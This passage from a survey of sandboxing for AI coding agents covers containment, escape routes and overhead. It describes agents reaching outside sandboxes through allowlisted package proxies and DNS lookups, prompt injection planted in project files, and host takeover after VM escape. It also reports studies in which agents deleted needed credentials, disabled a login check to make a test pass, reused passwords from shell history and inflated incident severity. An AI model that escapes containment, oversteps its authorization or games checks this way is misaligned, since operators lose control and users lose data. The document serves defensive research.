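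Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the attacks hard to carry out. An attacker would have to persuade a developer to trust a project containing hidden instructions. This requirement offers some protection, but developers often open unfamiliar projects, and coding agents routinely read files from them. Pillar has an interest in drawing attention to such handoffs between programs because it sells a product that monitors them, so the vendors' fixes are better evidence that the problem is real.

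A product can protect the files it knows to be dangerous, as Claude Code and Codex do with their own settings. But developer tools read many kinds of files, so it is hard to list every dangerous one. Cursor protected Git data by looking for a folder with Git's usual name, but Git also accepts other names. A more general fix is to run developer tools under the same restrictions as the agent. An editor extension that starts an interpreter from the project would then have no more access than the agent that wrote the interpreter. This may break extensions that need the developer's credentials or files elsewhere on the machine.

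Ghosh keeps the agent's files away from the host's tools until somebody has accepted them. The agent works inside the microVM on a copy of the project that leaves out Git data and credential files. Its changes come back as a patch, and a separate component decides on each file before the host writes any of them. Sensitive files need explicit consent. The host's editor therefore never reads a refused file, but it may still read a harmful file that was accepted, so the reviewer has to know which files can start programs.

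### Services with connections of their own

Each service on the sandbox's allowlist may have flaws, and it usually has network connections that the agent lacks. If the agent takes control of a service through such a flaw, it can use those connections.

Suppose a company runs four internal services. The sandbox allows the agent to contact the package proxy, which downloads software packages, and the test database. The proxy can connect to any site on the internet, and it also notifies a build server about new packages. The build server fetches passwords from a credential store. In the graph, each arrow is a connection that the network permits:

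```text
agent ----> package proxy ----> build server ----> credential store
  |               |
  |               +-----------> public internet
  |
  +-------> test database
```

Let N(x) be the set of destinations that x can contact directly:

- N(agent) = {package proxy, test database}
- N(package proxy) = {build server, public internet}
- N(build server) = {credential store}
- N(test database) and N(credential store) are empty.

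If the agent compromises the package proxy, it can reach every destination in N(agent) ∪ N(package proxy). This set contains the public internet and three services (the package proxy, the test database and the build server), up from the two services the agent could reach at the start. It still can't contact the credential store. If it also compromises the build server, N(build server) joins the union and the agent can reach all four services.

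Now suppose the company restricts the package proxy's outgoing connections to one public package registry. The build server asks the proxy for news of packages instead of waiting for a notification, so the proxy no longer needs to contact it. N(package proxy) becomes {package registry}, and the calculation changes:

| Services the agent has compromised | Reach before the restriction | Reach after the restriction |
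|---|---|---|
| None | Package proxy, test database | Package proxy, test database |
| Package proxy | Package proxy, test database, build server, public internet | Package proxy, test database, package registry |
| Package proxy and build server | All four services, public internet | The agent can no longer connect to the build server to attack it |

The sandbox's allowlist is the same before and after the restriction, so an audit of the sandbox alone would miss the difference. A firewall outside the package proxy has to enforce the restriction, because an agent that controls the proxy could change the proxy's settings. Even with the restriction, a compromised proxy can supply altered packages to the build server, so the server should check each package against a checksum, a short value computed from the original file.

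GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends this kind of restriction for package proxies. It also advises operators to block proxy functions that downloads never need, such as administration. Normal downloads follow a regular pattern, so a monitor can look for long connections, large outgoing transfers and repeated requests for packages that don't exist. Operators should protect any internal service that untrusted code can contact as carefully as one that faces the internet.

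The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models exploited a permitted package proxy that could reach the internet. In response, OpenAI planned to strengthen network and access protections across its research systems.

An agent can also use a service to reach outside the sandbox without taking control of that service. Ghosh describes a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by hiding traffic in domain name lookups, which the network filter didn't cover. Ghosh's microVM has no network interface, so it can't make such lookups, and the host resolves names for it. In the Vercel Sandbox finding, an approved server could pass data to an unapproved one while checking a certificate. The researchers told Smalley that Vercel did not yet have a fix (*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*,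 2026).

Limiting a service's outgoing connections also helps here, but some services must contact many destinations to work. Ghosh concedes that a permitted service that fetches files for its users may relay data from the agent's workspace, and the design does not prevent this. An operator can sometimes avoid this by downloading what the agent needs beforehand and removing the service from the allowlist.

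### The dispute over microVMs

Researchers disagree about whether a microVM is enough to contain an agent that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Prasakis defends microVMs because they keep the agent away from the host's kernel. Cloud providers already use this boundary to separate customers who run untrusted code. Ghosh considers hardware virtualization with few emulated devices the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine.

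Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, think this relies too much on the host. They point to agents that have escaped from containers and from virtual machines. In an ordinary microVM setup, the software that enforces the network policy runs on the host, which often also holds the access keys and the logs. An agent that escapes its virtual machine and takes over the host can change the policy, steal the keys and erase the evidence.

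The Airlock design uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory and processor state the hardware protects from the host's operating system and hypervisor. The agent runs in the first, and the second holds the policy, the keys and the logging software. The agent's machine has only two devices for outside communication, one for network connections and one for files, and the second machine serves both. It checks each request against the policy, adds a key if an approved request needs one, and records the operation. Trusted firmware ensures that only these two machines can use the direct channels between them.

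The designers assume that an attacker controls the kernel in the agent's machine and possibly the host. Even then, the agent should be unable to change the policy, read the keys or alter the log. A remote user can ask for attestation, a report from the hardware and firmware on the software that each machine started with. Attestation can reveal that the policy program had been modified at startup, but not whether it has been compromised since.

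Airlock also depends on a trusted base, which includes the processor, its firmware and all the software in the second virtual machine. That software includes its own kernel and has to process requests from a hostile agent. If it contains an exploitable flaw, the agent may be able to take over the component that enforces the policy. In case this happens, Airlock also records log entries in an external ledger, where later tampering would be detectable. The ledger preserves evidence of what happened before the takeover but can't stop the agent from using the keys.

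The recent incidents only partly support the case against microVMs. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a package proxy, and the Cowork escape used shared files. Neither attack needed a flaw in the hypervisor. Airlock might not have stopped the proxy attack, because its guarantees don't cover the misuse of approved remote services. They also don't cover physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, or denial of service, and Airlock reduces hidden communication channels without removing all of them.

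Their argument about the host is stronger. Ghosh's first version trusts the host completely and runs Firecracker without its jailer, an extra layer that confines the monitor process. The component that signs the records runs on the same host. Ghosh recommends a separate user account for the signer and a witness on another machine for stronger assurance. A company with its own servers could go further and move the policy software and keys to a second physical machine, with a firewall blocking every other route out of the agent's host. An agent that escaped its microVM would then control the first host, but the second machine would still enforce the network policy.

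For most coding tasks, a microVM that shares few files and has tightly restricted services seems a reasonable choice, since these incidents don't show agents routinely breaking hypervisors. An agent being tested for hacking ability needs a second boundary, because a single undiscovered flaw could expose the host and the test is meant to find such flaws. Airlock is still a prototype. Its designers estimated its performance on a development board that approximates the required Arm hardware, and a version for AMD or Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

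## What harm can happen inside the permissions?

An agent can do harm with the access it has, even if the sandbox has no flaws and is configured as intended. It can send data from a file it is allowed to read to a service it is allowed to contact. It can also take an action that the policy permits but nobody requested, such as deleting a file the user wanted to keep. In both cases the agent stays within its permissions, so the sandbox's log contains only approved operations.

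### Confidential contracts and a cloud model

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to compare a set of confidential contracts and summarize what has changed, without revealing their contents to other tools or in its answers to later prompts. Suppose the sandbox lets the agent read the contracts, write a summary file and call a model in the cloud.

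The agent could write either of two programs. One compares the contracts on the local machine and asks the cloud model only for a blank summary template. The other sends the cloud model the contracts and asks for a summary. Only the second program discloses anything, but the sandbox receives the same two requests from both:

| | Program that asks for a template | Program that sends the contracts | Sandbox's decision |
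|---|---|---|---|
| File access | Open the contracts | Open the contracts | Allow |
| Network access | Connect to the cloud model | Connect to the cloud model | Allow |
| Data in the request | A question about layout | The text of the contracts | No check |

The kernel checks access to the contracts when the program opens them, and the proxy checks the hostname when the program connects. In between, the program copies the text from one variable to another, which needs no permission. As Odersky and colleagues point out, the leak is this flow of data between two permitted operations, and it never crosses a sandbox boundary. Access control determines who may use a resource but, unlike information flow control, doesn't follow the data after somebody has read it.

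A proxy that decrypts traffic could search each request for text from the contracts, but it might miss an altered copy, as the upload check that looked for complete lines did. A request could also leak information without containing any of the text. If a program sends one request when a contract's price exceeds a million dollars and a different one when it doesn't, anyone who knows the program and sees the request can tell whether the price is above a million.

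A sandbox could also cut off the network as soon as a program opens a contract. That would stop the leak, but it would block the harmless program's request for a template too, because that program also reads the contracts. To tell the two programs apart, a check has to follow the data inside them. Odersky and colleagues do this with a type for confidential data that accepts only functions with no side effects.

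An ordinary coding agent can disclose a contract without making a second request. If it prints the contract to read it, the harness sends the text to the model's provider in the next prompt. Some companies accept this under their agreement with the provider. Odersky and colleagues don't trust the cloud model, so their design keeps confidential text out of the cloud model's prompts and uses a separate, trusted model to process that text.

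### Dangerous combinations of tools

The same problem can arise between tool calls that are minutes apart. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one. Later, the developer asks the agent to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private access key, so the agent publishes the key too. The researchers observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5.

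Copying a configuration file is usually harmless, and so is publishing a project, but together they can expose a key stored in the file. A fixed policy for the whole sandbox must either allow publication, which exposes the key, or block the network, which prevents the developer from publishing anything. The right decision depends on what the file contains and what the agent has already done. Adam and colleagues expect users to disable a blanket restriction quickly because it interferes with their work.

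Their own hybrid design combines code analysis with small sandboxes and judges each tool call by its effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. It works in three steps:

1. Before anyone uses a tool, a program analyzes the tool's code and produces a synopsis, a list of the effects it could have. In one example, a tool that claims only to write files also sends usage statistics to an outside server. The synopsis includes both effects.
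2. When the model requests a call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with a policy for that particular call. It can allow the call, refuse it or restrict it.
3. If it restricts the call, it sends the limits along with the request, and small sandboxes inside the tool enforce them. The tool's developer has to add these sandboxes, and the code analysis verifies that they cover every effect and that the tool can't alter their limits.

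When the agent publishes the project, the hybrid design can block the network for that call, or it can hide the configuration file and let the rest of the project reach GitHub.

Adam and colleagues tested three scenarios, each in an intended and a harmful version, by replaying recorded sessions under four forms of protection:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
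| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Hybrid design | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Anthropic's fixed sandbox let both the key and the hidden statistics out. It also blocked a change the user had requested to a shell start-up file, because such changes are usually dangerous. Code analysis alone was too strict in the same scenario, since it could not determine in advance which file the tool would write.

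The three scenarios illustrate the design but are too few to measure its reliability. The researchers also assume that something else supplies a correct policy for each call, including whether the configuration file is sensitive. Supplying that policy is arguably the hardest part of the problem. The prototype covers only tools written in Rust. It controls network access by domain, so it can't let an agent read posts on a website while blocking it from publishing there.

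### Permitted actions that nobody requested

An agent can also do harm without moving any data. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to tidy a folder of five files. Two were temporary files, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was the only remaining copy of the credentials for a production system. The agent deleted all five. A sandbox that lets the agent delete files in this folder would not block these deletions.

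The researchers call an action overeager if the user's request doesn't explicitly or implicitly authorize it and it either changes something or reads a location the researchers had marked as sensitive. Their benchmark contains 500 harmless requests that an agent can complete without taking any overeager actions. They ran about 7,500 trials with four harnesses and six models. They detected overeager actions by recording shell commands and the harness's own file operations, and by comparing the files before and after each run.

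In one trial, an agent that had to make a failing test pass did so by disabling the login check the test had run into. In another, an agent that had to deploy a service searched the shell history for a database password and used it. Rates of overeager behavior ranged from 0.2 to 27.7 percent, depending on the harness and model. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs and found 6 of the 25 flagged by the automatic rules acceptable, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. The researchers turned off approval prompts and ran Codex without its sandbox restrictions, so the results describe agents working unattended.

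A separate set of 76 scenarios tested whether telling the agent what it may do helps. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except that only one stated the authorized scope. Removing this statement raised Claude Code's overeager rate from 0.0 to 17.1 percent with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The effect was much weaker in the main benchmark, where the researchers also varied several other features of the scenarios. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 14.4 percent of scenarios with no stated scope and 11.8 percent of those with explicit limits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger effect came from 76 scenarios that Qu and colleagues had picked by hand, and they regard it as an upper bound. Stating the limits takes little effort and sometimes helps, but an agent can still ignore them. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues'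 *ScopeBench* (2026) ran eight models on security tests that they could complete only by breaking their stated limits. The models kept to those limits in 34.4 to 86.7 percent of runs.

The choice of harness also seems to matter. In the main benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 percent in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,000 runs and found that the harness explained more of the variation than the model did. But its highest rate, 57.2 percent, came from OpenHands with the model GLM-5, so the two studies give no stable ranking of products. *SNARE*'s overall rate of 19.5 percent is also a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers directed their runs toward the scenarios most likely to cause trouble.

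The same problem occurs outside coding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions would exceed it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right solution but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

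Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, since an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6 percent), so even a perfect defense against prompt injection would leave much of the problem unsolved. Rashidi found that none of the access-control or capability papers in the survey addressed unrequested actions of this kind.

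### Would a narrower sandbox help?

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) provides notation for testing the objection that the agents in these examples simply had too much access. P is the set of actions that the system permits, and D is the subset of P that the agent's assignment covers. An agent exceeds its assignment when it changes something through an action in P but outside D. A narrower sandbox removes actions from P. If P shrank until it equaled D, the agent could no longer exceed its assignment.

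Some restrictions of this kind cost very little, but others block the work itself:

| Harm | Narrower rule | Work the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a password from the shell history | Make the history unreadable | Very little |
| The agent deletes the only copy of the credentials | Forbid deletion in the folder | The cleanup that the user requested |
| The agent disables the login check | Make the login code read-only | Repairing a real fault in that code |
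| The agent publishes a key with the project | Block the network | Publishing the project |
| The agent sends the contracts to the cloud model | Remove the cloud model from the allowlist | Every use of that model, including requests without confidential text |

The cleanup shows why it is hard to make P equal D. A policy could protect the credentials by name, but whoever wrote it would have to know which files were worth keeping, and the user had left that judgment to the agent. The failing test is similar because the fault might be in the login code, which the agent would then need to edit. The corrected policy described earlier for fixing failing tests would not stop the agent from disabling the login check.

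Kanchi argues that organizations can't fit permissions to individual tasks at scale, because they grant permissions by role and may change assignments every hour. This seems too strong as a general claim, since the hybrid design by Adam and colleagues can set different limits for every tool call. Someone still has to supply the right limits each time, though. Reusing an earlier decision saves effort, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an evaluation with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

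The agent can instead ask the user when its instructions are unclear. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. This is only a correlation, and the agents that asked may have been more careful in other ways. Frequent questions also bring back the problem of users approving nearly everything.

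Even a sandbox with P equal to D would not protect the contracts if the assignment includes both reading them and using the cloud model. A company could avoid the leak by summarizing the contracts with a local model on a disconnected machine, which is sensible for a fixed, repetitive job. But the agent's own model would also have to run locally, or the harness would have to keep the contracts out of that model's prompts. The agent also couldn't look up an unfamiliar legal term online.

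An agent can also misuse an action in D. Kanchi simulated a security team in which two agents each had to resolve one incident before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident, and the experiment rewarded each agent for outperforming the other. An agent could win the slot by lowering the severity of its rival's incident, which was outside its assignment, or by exaggerating the severity of its own, which was within it.

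Kanchi then added a monitor that checked which agent was responsible for each incident, and separately tried a second model as a judge. Both blocked every attempt to change the rival's incident. In a setting where both agents could meet their deadlines, avoidable misses by the rival fell from 15 and 14 out of 40 episodes to at most 1. Neither defense detected an agent exaggerating the severity of its own incident. The sandbox can't remove the agent's permission to set that severity, because the agent needs it to report honestly. To detect exaggeration, a check would have to compare the reported severity with the facts of the incident.

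## What does runtime sandboxing cost?

A runtime sandbox adds overhead even if the agent never does anything harmful. The environment takes time to start, and each check adds a little more. The sandbox also occupies memory between tool calls, while the model generates its next response. If the sandbox blocks an operation halfway through a program, the agent has to deal with the unfinished work. If the harness requires a person's approval, the agent has to wait for it. Some of these overheads are thousands of times larger than others, so a buyer can learn very little from a single overhead percentage.

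### A formula for the added time

Suppose an agent writes N code snippets in a session and runs them all in one sandbox. On average, the sandbox adds this much time:

s + N(kd + qR)

Here s is the time it takes to start the sandbox. Each snippet attempts k operations that the sandbox checks, such as opening a file, and each check adds a delay d. With probability q, the sandbox refuses an operation partway through a snippet, and recovery takes time R.

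As an illustration, let s = 0.2 seconds, N = 20, k = 1,000, d = 2 microseconds, q = 0.05 and R = 5 seconds:

| Cost | Calculation | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the sandbox | s | 0.2 s |
| Checking operations | 20 × 1,000 × 2 microseconds | 0.04 s |
| Recovering from refusals | 20 × 0.05 × 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | | 5.24 s |

Recovery accounts for about 95 percent of the total, and the 20,000 checks together take a fraction of a second. Checking would take as long as recovery only if each snippet performed 125,000 operations, where kd equals qR.

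The total is an average that few sessions would match. If refusals are independent, about 36 percent of sessions have none and are delayed by only 0.24 seconds, while a session with two refusals is delayed by 10.24 seconds. A developer would notice little besides an occasional long delay.

The result also depends on whether the harness reuses the sandbox. If it starts a new one for every snippet, s applies 20 times and the total rises to 9.04 seconds. The formula covers only the agent's elapsed time, so it leaves out the price of idle memory and the time people spend on approvals.

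### Starting the environment

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a Linux machine with 8 GB of memory and an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, a six-core laptop processor. They ran a command that prints one line and exits, so nearly all the time went to startup. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds over running the command directly. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly a quarter of a second. They also list approximate startup times of 30 milliseconds for Bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but the benchmarks they describe cover only Sandlock and Docker.

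Wang and Zheng expect an agent to start dozens of commands a minute. At a quarter of a second each, starting 40 new containers would take about 10 seconds of every minute. The harness can avoid this delay by keeping one container open, but each command can then access whatever earlier commands left behind. Sandlock can instead start a program once, let it load what it needs, and then make separate sandboxed copies at about 1,900 per second.

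An empty sandbox is rarely ready for work, because most scripts need libraries. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, measured the time until a new sandbox had loaded everything a script imports. They used a server with two 48-core AMD EPYC processors and ran each sandbox under gVisor with 8 cores and 8 GB of memory. The workload was 1,535 data science scripts, and each method could use up to 15 GB of storage:

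| Method | Total startup | Average per script | Startup plus running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install libraries on demand | 7.31 h | 17.1 s | 9.85 h |
| One large image with common libraries | 2.07 h | 4.9 s | 4.73 h |
| One snapshot for each set of libraries | 0.98 h | 2.3 s | 3.88 h |
| Readie | 0.33 h | 0.8 s | 2.96 h |

A snapshot is a copy of a sandbox's memory, saved here after the libraries have loaded. Restoring one takes about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 milliseconds per megabyte. Larger snapshots therefore take longer to restore, but smaller ones may lack libraries that the script then has to import. Readie keeps 33 snapshots and, for each script, picks the one with the lowest estimated total time for restoring and importing. Storing one snapshot for every set of libraries would have needed 279 GB, which exceeded the storage limit, so that method had to fetch most of its snapshots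 from elsewhere.

All four methods use gVisor, so the differences between them come from installing and loading libraries. The table doesn't show how much overhead gVisor itself adds. A developer who runs scripts directly on a laptop installs each library once, but every new Python process still has to import it.

An operator can't rely on preparing the right libraries at the start of a session. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the agent imported new packages after its first turn in 30.8 percent of 6,833 agent sessions. Readie's average startup time rose from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds on scripts unlike those it had planned for, though it was still faster than the alternatives.

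The researchers then recorded an agent working on three data analysis benchmarks and replayed its code. Compared with the benchmarks' own sandboxes, Readie cut total startup time from 1.23 hours to 0.14. The combined startup and execution time fell by a much smaller proportion, from 4.40 hours to 3.35, because most of the programs ran for a long time. On the benchmark with short snippets, the combined time fell by a factor of 13. The replays exclude the model's inference time, so a user waiting for the agent would notice a smaller improvement.

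### Checking each operation

The cost of a check depends mainly on which software performs it. Sandlock leaves fixed rules to the kernel and sends other decisions to its supervisor. Wang and Zheng tested the fixed rules with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, using 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. A separate test measured the supervisor by sending small messages back and forth between two sandboxed programs:

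| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Redis delay that 99% of requests stay within | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Round trip for a small message | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds, with the supervisor | 19 microseconds |

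With fixed rules, Sandlock's effect on Redis was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The supervisor added about 35 microseconds to each round trip. Wang and Zheng consider this delay too small to matter for model calls, which take 0.1 to 10 seconds. The delay could matter for a test suite that makes 100,000 small queries to a local database. The suite would take about 3.5 seconds longer if both it and the database ran under the supervisor.

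gVisor's substitute kernel slows file access, so Redis is a poor stand-in for a program that opens thousands of files. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, in which gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent to sequential file reads. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so each new connection adds at most 1 percent to the response time.

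Maiti accepts the slower reads because these agents spend their time waiting for the model. The slowdown may matter more for a coding agent. If a build spends a minute reading files in sequence, an overhead of 20 to 40 percent adds 12 to 24 seconds, and that delay doesn't overlap with time spent waiting for the model.

A sandbox that separates tools from one another adds a different kind of overhead. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that isolates the third-party apps an assistant uses and makes them communicate through controlled interfaces. The paper compares this system with a version without isolation on LangChain benchmark queries. The overhead was 30 percent for 75.73 percent of the queries, and Rashidi summarizes it as under 30 percent on most. It was lowest for queries that used no apps and grew with the number of apps.

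This percentage applies to the whole query, so a 10-second answer would take 13 seconds. The extra time comes largely from components IsolateGPT adds, and its designers say that simple optimizations would remove much of it. They granted every permission request automatically, so their measurements exclude the time a person would take to respond.

The effect of the same sandbox can vary greatly with the work. The next table applies the illustrative values from earlier (0.2 seconds for startup and 2 microseconds per check) to three invented workloads without refusals:

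| Workload | Time without a sandbox | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 snippets in one sandbox, each with 1,000 operations and 2.5 s of thinking and running | 50 s | 0.24 s | 0.5% |
| One build with 5 million operations | 60 s | 10.2 s | 17% |
| 1,000 scripts of 50 ms, each with 1,000 operations and its own sandbox | 50 s | 202 s | 404% |

The first workload resembles an ordinary coding session, where waiting for the model makes the overhead hard to notice. The last is closer to automated testing or training, where a system may run many short programs without calling the model between them. A faster check would barely help the last workload, because startup causes 200 of its 202 extra seconds. The build's overhead comes mainly from file access, so whoever runs it should choose a sandbox with fast file access and can ignore startup time.

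Few designers of agent protections publish the measurements needed for such a choice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and compares six systems that enforce rules on an agent's actions. AgentSpec was the only one of the six with a reported overhead, a figure in milliseconds for evaluating a single rule. None of the 38 studies measured how much enforcement lengthens a whole task. These systems mostly check tool calls, so the survey does not cover operating system sandboxes comprehensively. Available measurements of those sandboxes come mainly from designers testing their own products on workloads they chose.

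### Memory held while the model thinks

A sandbox has to keep its files, processes and memory between tool calls, because the agent's next step usually builds on the last one. Operators often reserve a fixed number of processor cores and a fixed amount of memory for the whole task. While the model generates its next step, the cores are mostly idle but the memory stays in use. The idle time doesn't delay the agent, but the operator still pays for the machine.

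*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running three models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, excluding tasks that needed graphics processors. The sandbox's processors and memory accounted for 16.4 percent of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 percent with GPT-6 Luna, and the model accounted for the rest.

The sandbox's share of the cost grows as models become cheaper. Li and colleagues compared October 2026 prices for models that score at least 50 percent on an earlier version of the benchmark. The cheapest one released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest one released in July 2026 cost $0.111. The price of rented processors and memory stayed about the same.

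These shares include resources an agent would need even without a sandbox, such as a processor to compile code and memory to run it. The avoidable part is the capacity that is reserved but unused, which can be large. Li and colleagues gave their sandboxes a total of 56 cores and 112 GB of memory on an Amazon server. In AlgoTune, one of their benchmarks, the agent has to make programs faster. Each task reserves 8 cores and 16 GB, so only seven sandboxes fit at once. On a set of scientific tasks, full reservations left the server's processors 77 percent idle on average.

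An operator can instead admit more sandboxes than the server could support if all of them were busy. This works until several agents start heavy jobs at once and the jobs slow each other down. The slowdown is a particular problem for an agent that measures how fast its own code runs. When Li and colleagues replayed AlgoTune sessions on an overbooked server, the scores for identical solutions differed from the reference scores by 77 percent on average, with a very wide spread.

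TideSand, their alternative, holds a model's response until the server has room for the tool call it contains. The delay looks to the agent like a slow model. When memory runs short, TideSand also moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and loads it back before their next tool call. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservations did, and the average error in the AlgoTune scores fell to 4 percent. The researchers replayed recorded sessions at a high load, so an operator with a half-empty server should expect a smaller gain.

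Idle memory seldom matters much to a developer running one agent on a laptop, but a company that trains agents in thousands of sandboxes pays for the idle memory in each one and may need extra servers because of it.

### Undoing a run that stops halfway

Suppose a script has to rename 40 files and update a list of their names. The sandbox lets the script rename all 40 files but then blocks it from writing to the list, which still contains the old names. Blocking that one write leaves the project in a state that neither the user nor the agent planned.

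The recovery time R in the formula includes the time to restore the earlier state, or for the agent to inspect and repair the damage. It also includes the time for the model to read the error and rewrite the code, and for the new version to run. A check that rejects the script before it starts leaves nothing to restore, but the model still has to rewrite the script.

The simplest way to make a run reversible is to hold back its effects. Sandlock can store a program's file changes separately, then apply or discard them all when the program ends. YoloFS, described earlier, does something similar for a whole session. In Sandlock's default version, the supervisor handles the program's file operations, which delays each one. Another version avoids that delay by doing the same work inside a special file system.

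A full checkpoint includes the memory of every running process as well as the files, because a program such as a test server may have loaded changed files that stay in its memory after the files on disk are restored. Saving all of this each time would be slow. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that saves only the differences, because an agent's environment changes little from one step to the next. It stores files in layers and returns to an earlier state by switching layers. It also saves the state of running processes and keeps a prepared copy from which it can start new ones quickly. Rashidi reports that DeltaBox's checkpoints and rollbacks take single-digit milliseconds.

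Fast rollback reduces only part of R. Suppose restoring the old state takes 2 of the 5 seconds in the example, and writing and running a new version takes the other 3. Cutting the rollback time to 10 milliseconds lowers the session's average added time from 5.24 to 3.25 seconds. To reduce it further, the operator has to make refusals rarer, usually by correcting a policy that blocks legitimate work. DeltaBox's speed is more useful for the searches and training runs it was built for, in which a system repeatedly returns to the same point and tries something else.

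Checkpoints add overhead even when they are never used. TideSand limits this overhead by making checkpoints only before tool calls that seem likely to overload the server, and by making them while the model is thinking. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it made checkpoints for 0.6 to 2.9 percent of calls and rolled back at most 0.44 percent, with processor overhead below 2 percent. But TideSand rolls back to relieve a busy server. A system that rolls back after security refusals would need checkpoints more often, because it is hard to predict which snippet will break a rule.

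Rashidi also describes a sandbox that treats each agent action as a transaction, so the action either completes or leaves no trace. Its designers report that every rollback in their own evaluation succeeded, but a local rollback can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email or a payment. An agent restored to an earlier state may make the same payment again because it has no record of the first. Sandlock doesn't capture network effects either. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the harness accepts the run. This would help with a report that can wait, but not with a request whose response the program needs to continue.

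The formula also assumes that the agent recovers from a refusal and moves on, which it may not do. Dantas and colleagues discuss an experiment with two open-weight models on simulated customer transactions. The enforcement system blocked up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they often invented account details and tried again, and some tasks got stuck in a loop. Nobody has replicated these figures, and the survey gives them its lowest rating for certainty, but they still suggest limiting the number of retries and then asking a person for help.

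### The time people spend

People can also lose time before the agent starts. Prasakis asked 33 current and former users of agent sandboxes what difficulties they had had. Eight mentioned having to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight mentioned network problems and seven had trouble sharing files. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Prasakis recruited people through personal and university contacts and treats the answers as anecdotal, and the survey did not measure SideKernel's speed. But the answers fit measurements from other systems, where the checks themselves often add little overhead.

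Of the 68 coding agent users in the survey, 26 were running a sandbox. Among the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. A faster sandbox would do little to persuade either group. To reduce the setup work, SideKernel copies the user's agent configuration into the sandbox and keeps installed packages for later sessions.

A harness without a sandbox may interrupt the user for approval before almost every command, and the agent does nothing until the user answers. Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving (InfoQ, 2025). The prompts then provide less protection but still delay the work. This is one reason Anthropic relies on fixed limits to files and networks as well as on prompts, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains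 Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes.

A sandbox can save some of this time because the harness no longer has to request approval for commands that stay within the sandbox's limits. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic's introduction to sandboxing in Claude Code, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it counted prompts rather than minutes. The reduction may differ for teams whose agents need outside services more often.

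A sandbox can easily save more time than it adds. In the example with 20 snippets, suppose the harness would otherwise ask for approval once per snippet and the user takes 10 seconds to answer. An 84 percent reduction in prompts removes 16.8 of them on average and saves 168 seconds, while the sandbox adds 5.24 seconds. The sandbox would save time overall even if each answer took only a third of a second.

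A badly fitted policy saves less time, because each blocked command can bring another prompt. The comparison also assumes that the user was answering prompts before adding the sandbox. A developer who had already turned prompts off saves no waiting time. For that developer, the sandbox adds a few seconds and provides protection that was missing.

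## How can a type checker limit an agent's code?

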